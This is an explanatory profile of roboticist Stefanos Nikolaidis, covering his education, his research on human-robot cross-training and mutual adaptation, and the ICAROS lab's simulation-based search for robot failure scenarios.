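# Stefanos Nikolaidis: education, research career and the ICAROS robotics lab at USC

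## Who is Stefanos Nikolaidis, and how did he come to USC?

Stefanos Nikolaidis is a computer scientist who studies how robots and people can work together on physical tasks. He is an associate professor at the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles and leads its ICAROS robotics lab, according to *Stefanos Nikolaidis*, a profile from Archimedes, a Greek artificial intelligence research unit. He holds degrees from four universities in three countries and worked at a fifth before joining USC in 2018.

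### Human-robot interaction, policies and user studies

Nikolaidis studies human-robot interaction, or how people and robots affect each other when they share a task or a space. Working with people is harder for a robot than working alone. His doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, 2017), gives the example of a robot arm picking up a glass on its own. The arm needs the position and orientation of the glass, the locations of nearby objects, and a prediction of how those objects will move if it pushes them. Some of this will be uncertain, but the robot can reduce the uncertainty by checking the scene with its camera, or it can advance slowly and stop once its gripper detects the glass.

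A person at the same table has goals, and expectations about the robot, that no camera can observe directly. These also change, whereas a glass stays where it is until something pushes it. Someone who has watched the robot for five minutes may start doing the task another way.

Nikolaidis told USC's student newspaper, the Daily Trojan, that much of robotics has aimed at making machines more autonomous, so that a drone flies or a car drives by itself (*Humans and robots*, 2022). A robot in a team also has to adapt to its teammates' preferences and have what he calls a shared mental model with them, which is roughly the same picture of who will do what and when. He wants such a robot to be efficient and to behave in ways that workers find acceptable and trustworthy. These aims can conflict, since the quickest way to do a job may not be the way a given worker prefers.

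A *policy* is the rule a robot (or a modelled person) uses to choose an action in each situation. For the arm and the glass, the policy might be to look again if the position of the glass is uncertain, reach if it is clear, and close the gripper if it senses the glass. Researchers usually write a policy as π. Given a situation *s*, the policy returns an action π(*s*) or, if the rule involves chance, a probability for each possible action. An optimal policy gets the highest expected score on the designers' measure of success, such as the performance of the whole team.

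The thesis uses the same notation for people, with π superscript R for the robot's policy and π superscript H for the human's. The robot does not know the human's policy and has to estimate it from what the person does. Some of its actions are therefore useful mainly because the person's response narrows down what that policy could be. Others are useful because they steer the person towards a better way of doing the task. A robot following a fixed sequence of motions could not choose actions for either purpose. "People aren't robots, they don't do things the same way every single time," Julie Shah, later his adviser of record at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told MIT News in February 2013.

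The MIT News report described a *user study* by Nikolaidis and Shah, an experiment in which people carry out a task with a robot under controlled conditions. Each team of one person and one robot first practised in a virtual environment. In half of the teams, the person trained the robot conventionally, with positive or negative feedback. In the other half, the person and the robot swapped roles midway through the session. All the teams then did the task in the real world without swapping roles. The researchers measured how long the human and the robot moved at the same time and how long the human waited. Afterwards, a questionnaire covered whether the robot had worked according to the participants' preferences and how much they trusted it.

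Comparing the two halves matters because a participant's satisfaction might otherwise reflect either a good algorithm or just the novelty of working with a robot. Nikolaidis's thesis also contains simulated runs, in which a program plays the human. These are easy to repeat, but they only test a robot's policy against the researchers' own model of a person. The researchers need a user study to find out whether real people resemble that model.

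### Athens and Tokyo

Nikolaidis earned a BS in electrical and computer engineering at the National Technical University of Athens. One of his professors there, a robotics researcher, used a wheelchair after an operation that had gone badly. Nikolaidis told the Daily Trojan that the professor saw robotics as a way to improve his own life and the lives of others with limited mobility. "I found that very inspiring," Nikolaidis said.

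He recalled this in a 2022 interview after winning a prize, and people often simplify the story of how they started on such occasions. His early papers partly support his account, though. The abstract of one from 2009 opens with the prospect of home robots that assist elderly and disabled people.

The papers suggest that he had gone to Japan by then. His second degree was an MEng from the University of Tokyo. Some accounts of his career omit it, including the Daily Trojan profile and a biography he wrote for a talk a few years earlier, which begins at MIT. Fuller biographies include it, among them one from USC Viterbi, USC's engineering school, in July 2022, and the speaker's note for his seminar at the MERL laboratory, *Enhancing the Efficiency and Robustness of Human-Robot Interactions* (2024). Neither of these two gives a year for the degree.

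His publications give rough dates. A computer-science bibliography, *Stefanos Nikolaidis*, lists four papers by him from 2007 to 2009, all involving cameras. The first combined ceiling cameras with RFID tags (small radio labels) to locate objects. Another was about estimating the positions and orientations of several cameras. Both used a particle filter, a method that keeps many guesses about where something is, weights each by how well it fits the latest sensor reading, and discards the poor ones.

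The other two papers addressed where to place the cameras. *Optimal camera placement considering mobile robot trajectory* (Nikolaidis, Ueda and colleagues, 2008) took the robot's path into account. *Optimal Arrangement of Ceiling Cameras for Home Service Robots Using Genetic Algorithms* (Nikolaidis and Arai, 2009) started from the premise that homes are complicated, so a robot needs external sensors to work out its location. The cameras' positions and orientations affect both how much of the home they cover and how large the robot's location error is, and an arrangement with good coverage does not necessarily keep that error small.

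Nikolaidis and Arai used genetic algorithms to search for good camera arrangements. A genetic algorithm scores a set of candidate solutions, combines and slightly alters the better ones to make a new set, and repeats. They proposed the method both for a single objective and for several at once, where the search has to balance coverage against accuracy. They reported that it found the optimal arrangement under the constraints they had set. The search worked on simulated homes, but the results don't show how the cameras would have performed in a real one.

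Tamio Arai co-wrote both placement papers with Nikolaidis, and Ryuichi Ueda and Akinobu Hayashi joined them on the earlier one. The catalogue entries list no affiliations and do not identify Arai as an adviser, so the link between this work and the Tokyo degree is an inference from the dates and co-authors, though a fairly safe one. The research hardly involves people except as its eventual beneficiaries. Nikolaidis later returned to evolutionary search, and from 2020 he published regularly at the main conference on genetic and evolutionary computation.

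The only evidence that Nikolaidis worked in industry is an unconfirmed line in ScholarLink's *Dr. Stefanos Nikolaidis*, a profile on a website for applicants to graduate schools. It places him at the video game company Square Enix in Tokyo, with no dates or description of the work. The profile is somewhat credible because it also lists research posts at MIT and the University of Washington, which his own account confirms. But the biographies from USC Viterbi, MERL and Archimedes name no company. His bibliography lists nothing for 2010 and 2011, so he could have had a job outside academia then, though nothing connects Square Enix with those years.

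### MIT

Nikolaidis's publications resume in 2012, when their subject changes from cameras to human-robot teams. He and Shah presented *Human-Robot Interactive Planning using Cross-Training* at an aerospace conference in June 2012, so they must have been working together by then. Shah was an assistant professor of aeronautics and astronautics and headed the Interactive Robotics Group in MIT's computer science and artificial intelligence laboratory. The paper's catalogue record also names ABB, which makes industrial robots, and the Onassis Foundation, a Greek charitable body, apparently as funders. It is not evidence that Nikolaidis worked for ABB.

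In the acknowledgements to his doctoral thesis, Nikolaidis credits Shah with introducing him to "algorithmic human-robot collaboration" and describes his work in her group as the foundation of what followed. He earned a master's degree (SM) under her in the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics, with a thesis on methods for training people and robots to work as a team (Nikolaidis, 2014).

A February 2013 MIT News article, however, called him a PhD student, which does not fit easily with the rest of the record. His 2014 thesis, held by MIT's library, is for a master's degree. In his biography for a talk at the University of Maryland, Nikolaidis wrote that he had received an MS and worked as a research specialist in Shah's group before he went to Carnegie Mellon. He mentioned no doctoral study at MIT.

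Nikolaidis may have joined Shah's group intending to earn a doctorate and left with a master's, which is fairly common in American engineering schools, or the writer may have used "PhD student" loosely for any graduate researcher. No document shows which is correct. The thesis record and his own account are better evidence of his status at MIT, since a university library has to get the degree right and a journalist writing about an experiment does not. In any case, his doctorate is from Carnegie Mellon. His account does not make clear whether he held the research specialist post before, during or after his master's studies.

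### Carnegie Mellon, Seattle and Los Angeles

Nikolaidis earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, working under Siddhartha Srinivasa in the Robotics Institute's Personal Robotics Lab. His thesis is about mutual adaptation, in which the robot adjusts to the person while estimating how much the person will adjust to the robot.

The committee reflects how many fields the subject draws on. Besides Srinivasa, it included Emma Brunskill from the Robotics Institute, Jodi Forlizzi from the university's Human-Computer Interaction Institute, Ariel Procaccia from its computer science department, and David Hsu from the National University of Singapore. In the acknowledgements, Nikolaidis thanks Forlizzi for her advice on designing and running user studies, Brunskill for pressing him on the robustness of his models, and Procaccia for helping him write a paper in algorithmic game theory,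 which he had long wanted to do. He and Hsu had many hours of discussion, some during a visit to Singapore. He also thanks the Onassis Foundation, a sponsor whose name had appeared with his MIT paper five years earlier.

Srinivasa remembered Nikolaidis as "fearless and committed to running user studies", and as someone who would read cognitive psychology papers if the work called for it. He was speaking to the Daily Trojan after his former student had won an award, so warmth is to be expected, but the praise is fairly specific and matches the thesis, in which Nikolaidis tested his models on human participants in several settings. Srinivasa also recalled Nikolaidis's work on trust. He said everyone has a rough sense of what it means to trust someone, and the hard part is turning that into a mathematical model.

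The Robotics Institute announced Nikolaidis's defence of his thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, for Monday, October 2. The notice omits the year, but it must have been 2017, because October 2 fell on a Monday that year and the finished thesis is dated December 7, 2017. According to his own biography, he graduated that December.

He then followed Srinivasa to the University of Washington in Seattle, where he became a research associate in the Department of Computer Science and Engineering. He gave this as his current post in the biography for the Maryland talk, which he wrote after graduating in December 2017, and USC Viterbi says he joined its faculty in 2018. He therefore spent about a year in Seattle at most, unless he started there before finishing his doctorate. At USC he set up the Interactive and Collaborative Autonomous Robotics Systems (ICAROS)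 lab.

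## What did he find at MIT and Carnegie Mellon?

At MIT, Nikolaidis found that a person and a robot worked together more smoothly after practising each other's roles. The robot in that work was meant to learn what the person wanted. At Carnegie Mellon, he asked what a robot should do when the person prefers a less effective way to do the task, and whether it can change the person's mind without losing their trust.

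### Cross-training

Human teams use cross-training to teach members about each other's work. Earlier research had tied one form, in which members swap roles, most closely to better team performance. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) adapted role-swapping for a robot in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*. In their test task, the person places screws in three positions and the robot drills them. Some participants liked to place every screw before any drilling began, while others wanted the robot to drill each one straight away.

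The robot's program keeps two sets of numbers. The transition probabilities, T(*s*, *a*, *s*′), describe how the person is likely to act. Each is the probability that, if the robot does *a* when the workbench is in situation *s*, the person will act so that situation *s*′ comes next. The rewards, R(*s*, *a*), score how good it is for the robot to do *a* in situation *s*. Together they form a Markov decision process, a common model of decisions under uncertainty, and a standard calculation finds the policy with the highest expected total reward.

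Each round of training has two phases. In the forward phase, the person places screws and the robot drills, as they will in the real task. The program counts what the person does in each situation and updates T. In the rotation phase they swap. The person now drills, and the robot places screws in the way that T predicts the person would. Whenever the person takes action *a* in situation *s*, the program adds a fixed amount *r* to the reward for that action:

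R(*s*, *a*) ← R(*s*, *a*) + *r*

The program then recalculates the policy, and the next round starts. Someone who likes to drill immediately will do so when standing in for the robot, so those actions gain reward and the robot begins to choose them.

The user study that compared cross-training with reward training (feedback on each of the robot's actions) had 36 participants from MIT. In both groups, the robot started with a policy that clearly conflicted with what the participant had asked for, so that it had something to learn. For the real task, participants worked with an industrial robot called Abbie.

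After cross-training, the person and the robot moved at the same time for an average of 5.44 seconds, 71% longer than the 3.18 seconds after reward training. People also spent less time waiting for the robot, an average of 7.19 seconds compared with 10.17. Nikolaidis and Shah reported this as a 41% decrease, and MIT News repeated the figure, but the decrease between those averages is 29%. The 41% probably came from the reverse comparison, since the reward-trained people waited 41% longer than the cross-trained ones.

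These timings cover only 20 of the 36 participants, those who preferred to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the previous one. The restriction makes sense, because someone who places all the screws first has to wait however good the robot is, but it leaves a small sample. The questionnaire results cover both groups in full. On a five-point scale, cross-trained participants rated the statement "Abbie is trustworthy" 4.05 on average, compared with 3.00 in the other group. They also agreed more strongly that the robot had worked according to their preferences.

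It is less clear why cross-training helped. Shah told MIT News that she attributed the improvement to the person, who learns what the robot can do by taking its place. But the robot had also learned more. After cross-training, its policy matched 96% of the drilling actions participants wanted, compared with 75% after reward training. Because both the person and the robot learned differently under cross-training, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

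### Preference as a hidden variable

In his master's thesis, *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques* (2014), Nikolaidis reported that the policies a robot learned in this way were not robust when people changed their behaviour after training. If a worker who had always placed all the screws first started placing them one at a time, the robot would still act on the old pattern.

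He addressed this by treating the person's preference as something the robot can never observe and must keep estimating. He used a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP), in which the robot can observe some facts, such as which holes have screws in them, but not others. The robot assigns a probability to each possible preference and updates these probabilities after every action the person takes.

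*Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014) describes the screw task in detail. A clustering program used demonstrations from 18 people to sort them into two types. "Safe" people placed all the screws before drilling began, and "efficient" people had the robot drill each screw as soon as it was in place. For each type, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would make people's behavior sensible. The robot then only had to identify a new worker's type, which is much quicker than training with each person from scratch.

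In his master's thesis, Nikolaidis found that the new policy remained robust as people's behaviour deviated further from the training data. He tested it on data from the earlier experiments rather than with new workers. In a later experiment, people worked with the robot and felt that it anticipated their actions. On complicated jobs, they finished faster than when they specified the robot's actions by hand.

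### Equal partners and the bounded-memory model

In all of this work the person leads and the robot follows. In his doctoral thesis, Nikolaidis pointed out that a robot may have information its partner lacks, and proposed an "equal-partners" model. A robot that follows adopts the person's reward function. An equal partner has its own, based on how well the team does, and takes into account that its actions can change what the person does next.

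In his main example, a person and HERB, a mobile robot that can handle objects, have to carry a table out of a room. They can turn it so that HERB faces the door or faces away from it. Facing the door is better because HERB's forward sensor can then detect the exit, but someone new to the robot may not know this and may prefer the other way. If the two try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

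To choose well, HERB needs to predict how the person will respond to a disagreement. Nikolaidis used a bounded-memory model, which assumes that people react only to the last few steps, an idea he took from work in economics and psychology on the limits of human rationality. At each step where the person sees the robot following a different plan, they switch to the robot's plan with probability α, their *adaptability*, and keep to their own with probability 1 − α. HERB can't observe α, so Nikolaidis treated it as the hidden variable in a MOMDP.

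As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose α can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the robot starts by treating these values as equally likely. The person and the robot have just had their first clash, which is no evidence about α because the person had not yet seen the robot's move. The robot now repeats its move and the person refuses to switch. Someone with adaptability α refuses with probability 1 − α, so the robot multiplies its three starting probabilities by 1, 0.5 and 0, then rescales them to add up to 1. It does the same after a second refusal.

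| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Chance of a switch at the next try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| After one refusal | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.17 |
| After two refusals | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |

Whether the robot should give way also depends on the rewards. Suppose its preferred goal is worth 20 points, the person's is worth 10, and each further step of deadlock reduces the team's eventual score by a tenth. Giving way now earns 10 points. After one refusal, trying once more and then giving way if that fails earns on average 0.9 × (0.17 × 20 + 0.83 × 10), or about 10.5, so the robot should try again. After two refusals, the same plan earns on average 0.9 × (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10), or 9.9, so the robot should give way.

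The real model had five possible values of α and 3,670 states in all. Nikolaidis first assumed that people reacted only to the previous step. In a pilot with 30 people, however, the person and the robot kept switching back and forth in 23% of cases, like two pedestrians trying to get past each other, and the robot mistook a return to the person's original plan for a willingness to adapt. Extending the model's memory to three steps fixed this.

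### The table-carrying study

In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) tested the method online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos. The researchers told participants that the table started at a slight angle, which made the worse goal look closer, and excluded anyone who still preferred the robot's goal. Each participant worked with one of three robots. One always pursued its own goal, one learned the person's preference through cross-training, and one used the new mutual-adaptation policy.

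With the mutually adaptive robot, 57% of participants switched to the better goal, compared with 26% of those who cross-trained (*p* = 0.036). Everyone who worked with the insistent robot switched, because they could not finish the task otherwise, but they rated it less trustworthy than the adaptive one (*p* = 0.048). Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between these two robots. Participants trusted the adaptive robot no less than the cross-trained one, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale.

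The comparison with cross-training is a little unfair, since that method is meant to learn people's preferences, not change them. The more interesting finding is that the robot could change many people's minds without a noticeable loss of trust. The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence that people changed their minds, though. The difference in trust between this robot and the insistent one only just reached the usual threshold for significance, and participants rated their trust after a few minutes with a robot on a screen.

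### Deliberate failure, joysticks and speech

People can also adapt by learning what a robot cannot do. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues modelled this as a repeated game in which the person gradually discovers the true payoffs. In their experiment, a robot cleared bottles from a table while a person cleared cups. The person did not know that the robot could not lift the farther bottle with water in it.

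If the robot went for both bottles straight away, it failed and the team scored 0 for the round. Once the person had learned to empty the bottle and move a bin out of the way, the team could score 4. If the robot stayed idle, the team was guaranteed 2. The researchers assumed a 90% chance that a person would learn from a failure. Over three rounds, going for both bottles from the start would then earn about 7.6 points on average, compared with 6 for staying idle, so the robot should fail on purpose in the first round.

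They compared this robot with one programmed to assume that people would work out all its limits from any single action. The comparison robot began with the nearer bottle, then tried for both and often failed, because most participants had not realised that the second bottle was a problem. Across 60 participants, the robot that failed early scored 42% higher, or 52% higher when the experimenters gave both robots information about what participants had learned.

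In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), Nikolaidis, Yu Xiang Zhu, Hsu and Srinivasa applied mutual adaptation to shared autonomy, in which a robot combines a person's joystick input with its own decisions. They had 51 people use a real robot arm to clear two bottles, and treated whichever bottle a participant did not choose first as the better choice. With the adaptive arm, 9 of 16 people had switched to the other bottle by the last of three trials. With an arm that only helped them, 15 of 17 kept to their first choice throughout.

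Participants trusted the adaptive arm more than one that ignored their wishes, and about as much as the one that helped them. But the researchers had warned users of the adaptive and helpful arms that the robot had "a mind of its own". Nikolaidis mentions no such warning for the arm that ignored people, so the warning may account for some of the difference in trust.

Nikolaidis used the table-carrying task again in an online study with 151 people, described in his doctoral thesis. He found that spoken commands persuaded more people than movement did. All the participants whose robot could give commands, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", switched to its goal, compared with 60% of those with a silent robot. Trust in the two robots was equivalent.

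A robot that could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" did less well. It persuaded 79% of participants, not significantly more than the silent robot did, and some didn't believe what it said. Dropping "I think" made no significant difference. Nikolaidis did not conclude that robots should always talk, because factories are often too noisy and speech can give people an inflated idea of a robot's physical abilities.

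### Steering people against their preference

An obvious objection is that a robot that works this way pushes people towards something they did not choose. Nikolaidis answered that the robot keeps to its own plan only while the person seems likely to adapt. If someone keeps refusing, it does the job their way, even though the result is worse. He also measured trust, because people may stop using a robot that overrides them.

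This protects stubborn people better than compliant ones. In a follow-up to the table-carrying study with 43 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that participants were more likely to adapt if they began with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves. These people may also be the least likely to resist a bad suggestion. A high trust rating also doesn't show that the robot guided people well. In the joystick study, people trusted the arm, but the "better" bottle was better only because the researchers had defined it that way in the robot's reward function.

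The balance between insisting and giving way also depends on the penalty the designer sets for disagreeing with the person. In simulations of the joystick task, the robot ignored the person when the penalty was slightly below the chosen value of 0.32, and almost always followed them when it was 0.45 or above. Nikolaidis suggested that a robot could instead estimate trust directly, as another hidden variable. He was already working on mathematical models of trust with Srinivasa, Hsu, Min Chen and Harold Soh. This work continued in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), which is about learning a model of trust and planning with it.

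### Does adaptability carry over to another task?

If α were a stable trait, a robot could learn it once and reuse it. In the follow-up study, 43 people did the table-carrying task in two parts, and the robot's estimate of α was reset in between. Those who had refused to adapt trusted the robot more after it gave way to them. Nikolaidis had expected this to make them more willing to adapt, but only 13% of them adapted in the second part.

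He and his colleagues then had 58 people carry the table with HERB and then pass it in a hallway, where HERB aimed for the side the person preferred. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% did so again in the hallway, while only 50% of those who had adapted adapted again. Adapting once therefore didn't predict whether a person would adapt the next time. Overall, behaviour in the first task explained about 12% of the variation in the second.

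The participants' comments suggest why. Those who had insisted had seen HERB give way and expected the same in the hallway. "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground," one wrote. Those who had adapted had never seen it yield, and some of them held their side of the hallway simply because they thought people should walk on the right. Nikolaidis and his colleagues suspected that people become less adaptable as they come to believe the robot will adapt, but left testing this to a later study.

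## What does the ICAROS lab work on?

Nikolaidis founded the ICAROS lab in 2018. Its mission, according to its *ICAROS Group Members* page, is to enable robots to help people with everyday tasks in human environments. The lab has two lines of research. The first, computational human-robot interaction, continues his earlier work on robots that adapt to people. The second, automatic scenario generation, uses simulation to search for situations that show how such a robot behaves and where it fails.

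A robot that adapts will act differently with each person and in each room, so its designers can't test every combination by hand. In *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, Nikolaidis (2024) gave the example of a robot arm that helps someone steam vegetables. The person empties the boiling water into the sink, and the robot puts the pot back on the stove. This works well in a user study. But in a real home, the stove is farther from the sink, and one day the person forgets to empty the pot. The robot picks it up, stretches towards the stove, reaches the load limit of its joints and drops the boiling water.

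Nikolaidis told the Daily Trojan that homes are a very challenging setting for robots because they have several users and are places "where everything is chaotic." He called assistance at home, especially for people with disabilities or limited mobility, one of the main goals of the field. His view that robots should adapt to their teammates' preferences and act in ways workers find trustworthy therefore applies beyond factories.

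### A robot that combs hair

Soon after arriving in Los Angeles, Nikolaidis visited the Rancho Los Amigos National Rehabilitation Center, showed stroke patients videos and slides of a robot arm, and asked what they would like it to do. Some wanted help with eating, which he had already worked on. One woman said her messy hair affected her self-image and she would like a robot to help her comb it. Maja Matarić, a USC professor and his faculty mentor, told the Daily Trojan that engineers tend to guess what stroke survivors need, such as a robot to reach for things, without asking them.

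*Design and Evaluation of a Hair Combing System* (Dennler, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes the robot that followed, which has a depth camera and a lightweight arm. A neural network finds the hair in the camera image, and the user clicks on a starting point. The program works out which way the hair runs at each pixel and follows that direction in small steps until the path leaves the hair. It converts the path into arm movements that keep the comb's teeth pointing into the hair. The user sees a preview and can reject it. Dennler and colleagues kept the user in control because full autonomy limits people's choices and makes them less willing to accept a robot that makes mistakes.

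They asked 48 people online to rate paths drawn on computer-generated hairstyles, on a scale from −3 to 3. Paths that followed the hair's flow averaged 1.53 for their ability to brush the hair, compared with 0.99 for paths that took the shortest route downwards and 1.70 for paths drawn by a person. All the differences were statistically significant. Another 30 people watched videos of the robot combing hair. This is reasonable evidence that the paths look right, but people judging pictures and videos can't report how the combing feels.

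In later work on physical contact, Nikolaidis and colleagues presented a soft gripper for hair care in 2025. According to the abstract on the ICAROS lab's publications page, the gripper put 74.1% less force on the head than rigid grippers while grasping a similar amount of hair.

### Predicting how someone will assemble something

The lab also continued the MIT work on learning workers' preferences. According to Dawson (2023), writing for USC Viterbi, Nikolaidis and his doctoral student Heramb Nemlekar aimed to teach robots to predict human preferences in assembly tasks. The lab's press list includes articles about a robot helping to build IKEA furniture (2021) and a remote-controlled plane (2022).

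In the screw-drilling experiments at MIT, people showed the robot how they liked to do the same task they would later share with it. That takes a lot of effort when the product has many parts. Nemlekar, Nikolaidis and colleagues instead had the robot learn people's preferences from a short, simple task and apply them to a longer one. For example, someone who leaves the awkward parts of a small kit until last might do the same with a large one.

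The difficulty is choosing the short task, which experts had previously done by hand. In a 2024 paper, Nemlekar and colleagues proposed two ways to score candidate tasks automatically. One is based on how accurately the robot can learn a person's preferences from the task, and the other on how well it can then predict the person's actions in the long task, even if it learns their preferences less accurately. They tested both in simulation and in two assembly studies with people. The ICAROS lab reports that short tasks with high scores on either measure led to better predictions, and that those chosen for prediction alone could be simpler.

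People also reveal their preferences as they browse options. In a 2025 study, Nathaniel Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić had 25 people design signals for a small robot called Kuri, and used the options each person explored or ignored as training data. With a separate group of 42 people, features learned from this data captured preferences better than features learned without it.

### How quality diversity search works

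To find failures in simulation, a program has to choose which scenarios to run. Choosing at random covers little of the range of possible scenarios. If a program scatters objects randomly over a table, for example, the average distance between them will usually be similar, and very crowded or very spread-out tables will rarely come up. Searching for the single worst scenario isn't much help either. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) pointed out in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* that it tends to produce unlikely cases, such as a user who constantly pushes the joystick the wrong way.

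The researchers used quality diversity optimization, which looks for many good solutions that differ in chosen respects. In robot testing, a "good" scenario is one in which the robot does badly. The researchers chose an objective *f*, such as the time the robot took, and one or more measures, such as the distance between two objects. They divided the range of the measures into cells, which together form an archive. They then tried to fill as many cells as possible with scenarios and maximize the total of the cells' *f* values.

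MAP-Elites, a widely used algorithm of this kind, starts with random scenarios. It simulates each one, calculates its objective and measures, and finds the matching cell. If the cell is empty or holds a scenario with a lower objective, the algorithm stores the new scenario there. It then repeatedly picks a stored scenario at random, alters it slightly and tests the result in the same way.

Suppose a user guides a robot arm towards one of two bottles with a joystick, and the robot has to work out which bottle they want. The objective is the time taken, up to a limit of 10 seconds. The measures are the distance between the bottles ("near" if under 15 cm) and the average sideways error in the user's input ("low" if under 2.5 cm), which gives four cells. With invented numbers, a search might begin like this:

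| Scenario | Distance | Error | Time | Cell | Outcome | Archive total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (random) | 24 cm | 1 cm | 4 s | far, low | stored | 4 |
| B (random) | 8 cm | 4 cm | 7 s | near, high | stored | 11 |
| C (B altered) | 7 cm | 2 cm | 6 s | near, low | stored | 17 |
| D (C altered) | 9 cm | 1.5 cm | 10 s | near, low | replaces C | 21 |
| E (A altered) | 22 cm | 2 cm | 3 s | far, low | discarded | 21 |

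A search for only the worst scenario could have discarded C, because B was slower. This search kept C because its cell was empty, and altering C led to D, in which the robot never reached the bottle even though the user was steering fairly well.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis found a real failure like this. They tested a published shared autonomy program that Srinivasa, Nikolaidis's doctoral adviser, had helped develop. They chose it because it had worked robustly in many settings. If the two bottles stood one behind the other in front of the robot, the arm never reached the right one, even with a nearly perfect user. The search found more varied failures than random sampling or a standard optimizer did, and the researchers reproduced some on a real arm. They later used the failures to change how the robot weighed its possible movements, which fixed the problem.

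### Faster searches and the pyribs library

MAP-Elites alters scenarios in random directions. In 2020, Nikolaidis and colleagues introduced CMA-ME, which tracks which alterations have improved the archive and makes more like them. However, it stops searching a promising area too soon. For example, if it finds five scenarios in a row that score 100 in the same initially empty cell, it counts the first as an improvement of 100 and the other four as 0.

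CMA-MAE, a successor from 2023, compares each new scenario with a threshold that rises gradually. If the threshold moves halfway to the new score each time, the same five scenarios count as improvements of 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. This also helps when many scenarios have the same score, for example because the robot runs out of time in all of them. The thresholds rise fastest in the cells the search visits most, which pushes the search towards cells it has visited less.

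The lab makes these methods available in pyribs, a free Python library that it presented in 2023. Users can build a quality diversity algorithm from interchangeable parts and swap one to try a new variant.

### Testing a robot that shares a workspace

Simulating a few seconds of joystick control takes little compute, but simulating longer tasks can take minutes. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) studied a longer collaborative task, in which a person sticks labels on three packages while a robot arm stamps them. The robot guesses which package the person is heading for and goes to a different one.

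They trained a neural network to predict how a scenario would turn out. The search first uses these predictions to collect scenarios that seem likely to go badly for the robot. The program then simulates some of them, stores the results in the archive and retrains the network on those results. If the network has wrongly predicted a failure, the simulation exposes the error and the next round of training can correct it.

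Bhatt and colleagues compared two versions of this method with random search, MAP-Elites and CMA-MAE. One version used CMA-MAE to search the network's predictions. The other also used gradients, which show how a small change to the scenario would change the prediction. Each method simulated 10,000 scenarios per run. The researchers ran each existing method ten times and each new one five times, then compared the archive totals.

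In the joystick task, the archive's measures were the distance between objects and the noise in the user's input. The package task had two archives. One used the smallest distance between packages and the robot's confidence in a wrong guess. The other used how far the robot moved and how long the person and robot waited for each other.

Both new versions beat all three existing methods in the first two set-ups (*p* < 0.001). In the third, they beat random search and CMA-MAE but not MAP-Elites, probably because small changes to the packages' positions were enough to vary the robot's path. Using gradients helped in the joystick task and hurt in one of the package set-ups. The neural network saved computing time only in the package task. In the joystick task, running and training it took longer than the simulations it replaced.

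The failures had several causes. In one, the robot set off for a package before it could tell that the person was heading for the same one, and had to go all the way back for another. In a different scenario, it guessed correctly where the person was going, but the packages' positions brought the arm close to its joint limits or to hitting itself, so it had to stop and plan a new route. Sometimes the person and the robot worked on different packages without trouble until both needed the same one. The search also turned up bugs in the researchers' software, including one where the simulated arm couldn't reach packages that the real arm could.

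### What simulated people can and can't replace

In these searches, a program simulates the human. For the joystick task, Fontaine and Nikolaidis drew a straight line to the chosen bottle and shifted five points along it sideways by up to 5 cm. They described this as one of many possible ways to simulate a user, and called experiments with people fundamental. Bhatt and colleagues likewise presented their method as a complement to user studies and acknowledged that their human models were simple.

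To check that the failures were not just products of the simulator, Bhatt and colleagues recreated four of them with a real robot arm and a person who copied the simulated human's movements. This shows only that the failures happen if someone moves that way. The researchers did not let people act freely because the failures are so rare that the test would have needed a very large number of participants. A designer can therefore learn from the archive what can go wrong, but not how often. Nikolaidis has suggested searching over more realistic models of people, including models of human strategies learned from data.

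### Search without cells

Archives also become unwieldy as the number of measures grows. Ten divisions per measure give 100 cells for two measures, but 10 quadrillion for sixteen. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, did away with cells. They treat each solution as a lamp that lights up the area around it, with better solutions shining more brightly, and try to light as much of the space as possible. Their algorithm, SQUAD, maximizes an approximation of this:

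Σ *f*ᵢ − Σ √(*f*ᵢ*f*ⱼ) · exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ²/γ²)

The first sum adds up the quality of all the solutions. The second subtracts a penalty for each pair of solutions, which shrinks as the distance *d* between the two grows. Two identical solutions of quality 9 together score 18 − 9 = 9, the same as one alone, while two very different ones score almost 18. Raising γ makes the search favour variety over quality.

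Older methods from the lab did slightly better than SQUAD on a benchmark with four measures. With sixteen measures, SQUAD had the highest average on both overall scores, although its lead over CMA-MAEGA, the gradient version of CMA-MAE, was not significant on one of them. In a harder test, the algorithms had to generate varied images of a film noir detective, and SQUAD scored about 2,550, compared with 390 for the next best.

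SQUAD needs gradients, however, and robot simulators usually can't supply them, so testing robots with SQUAD would probably require a neural network like the one Bhatt and colleagues trained. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had already shown how much gradients can help in *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (2021). On one benchmark, their method filled every cell, while MAP-Elites filled about 1%.

### Working with unfamiliar partners

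Nikolaidis's doctoral research showed that a person who adapts to a robot in one task may not do so in the next. A robot or software agent therefore has to keep updating its model of its partner. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which he wrote with nine co-authors, addresses this problem in a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook together.

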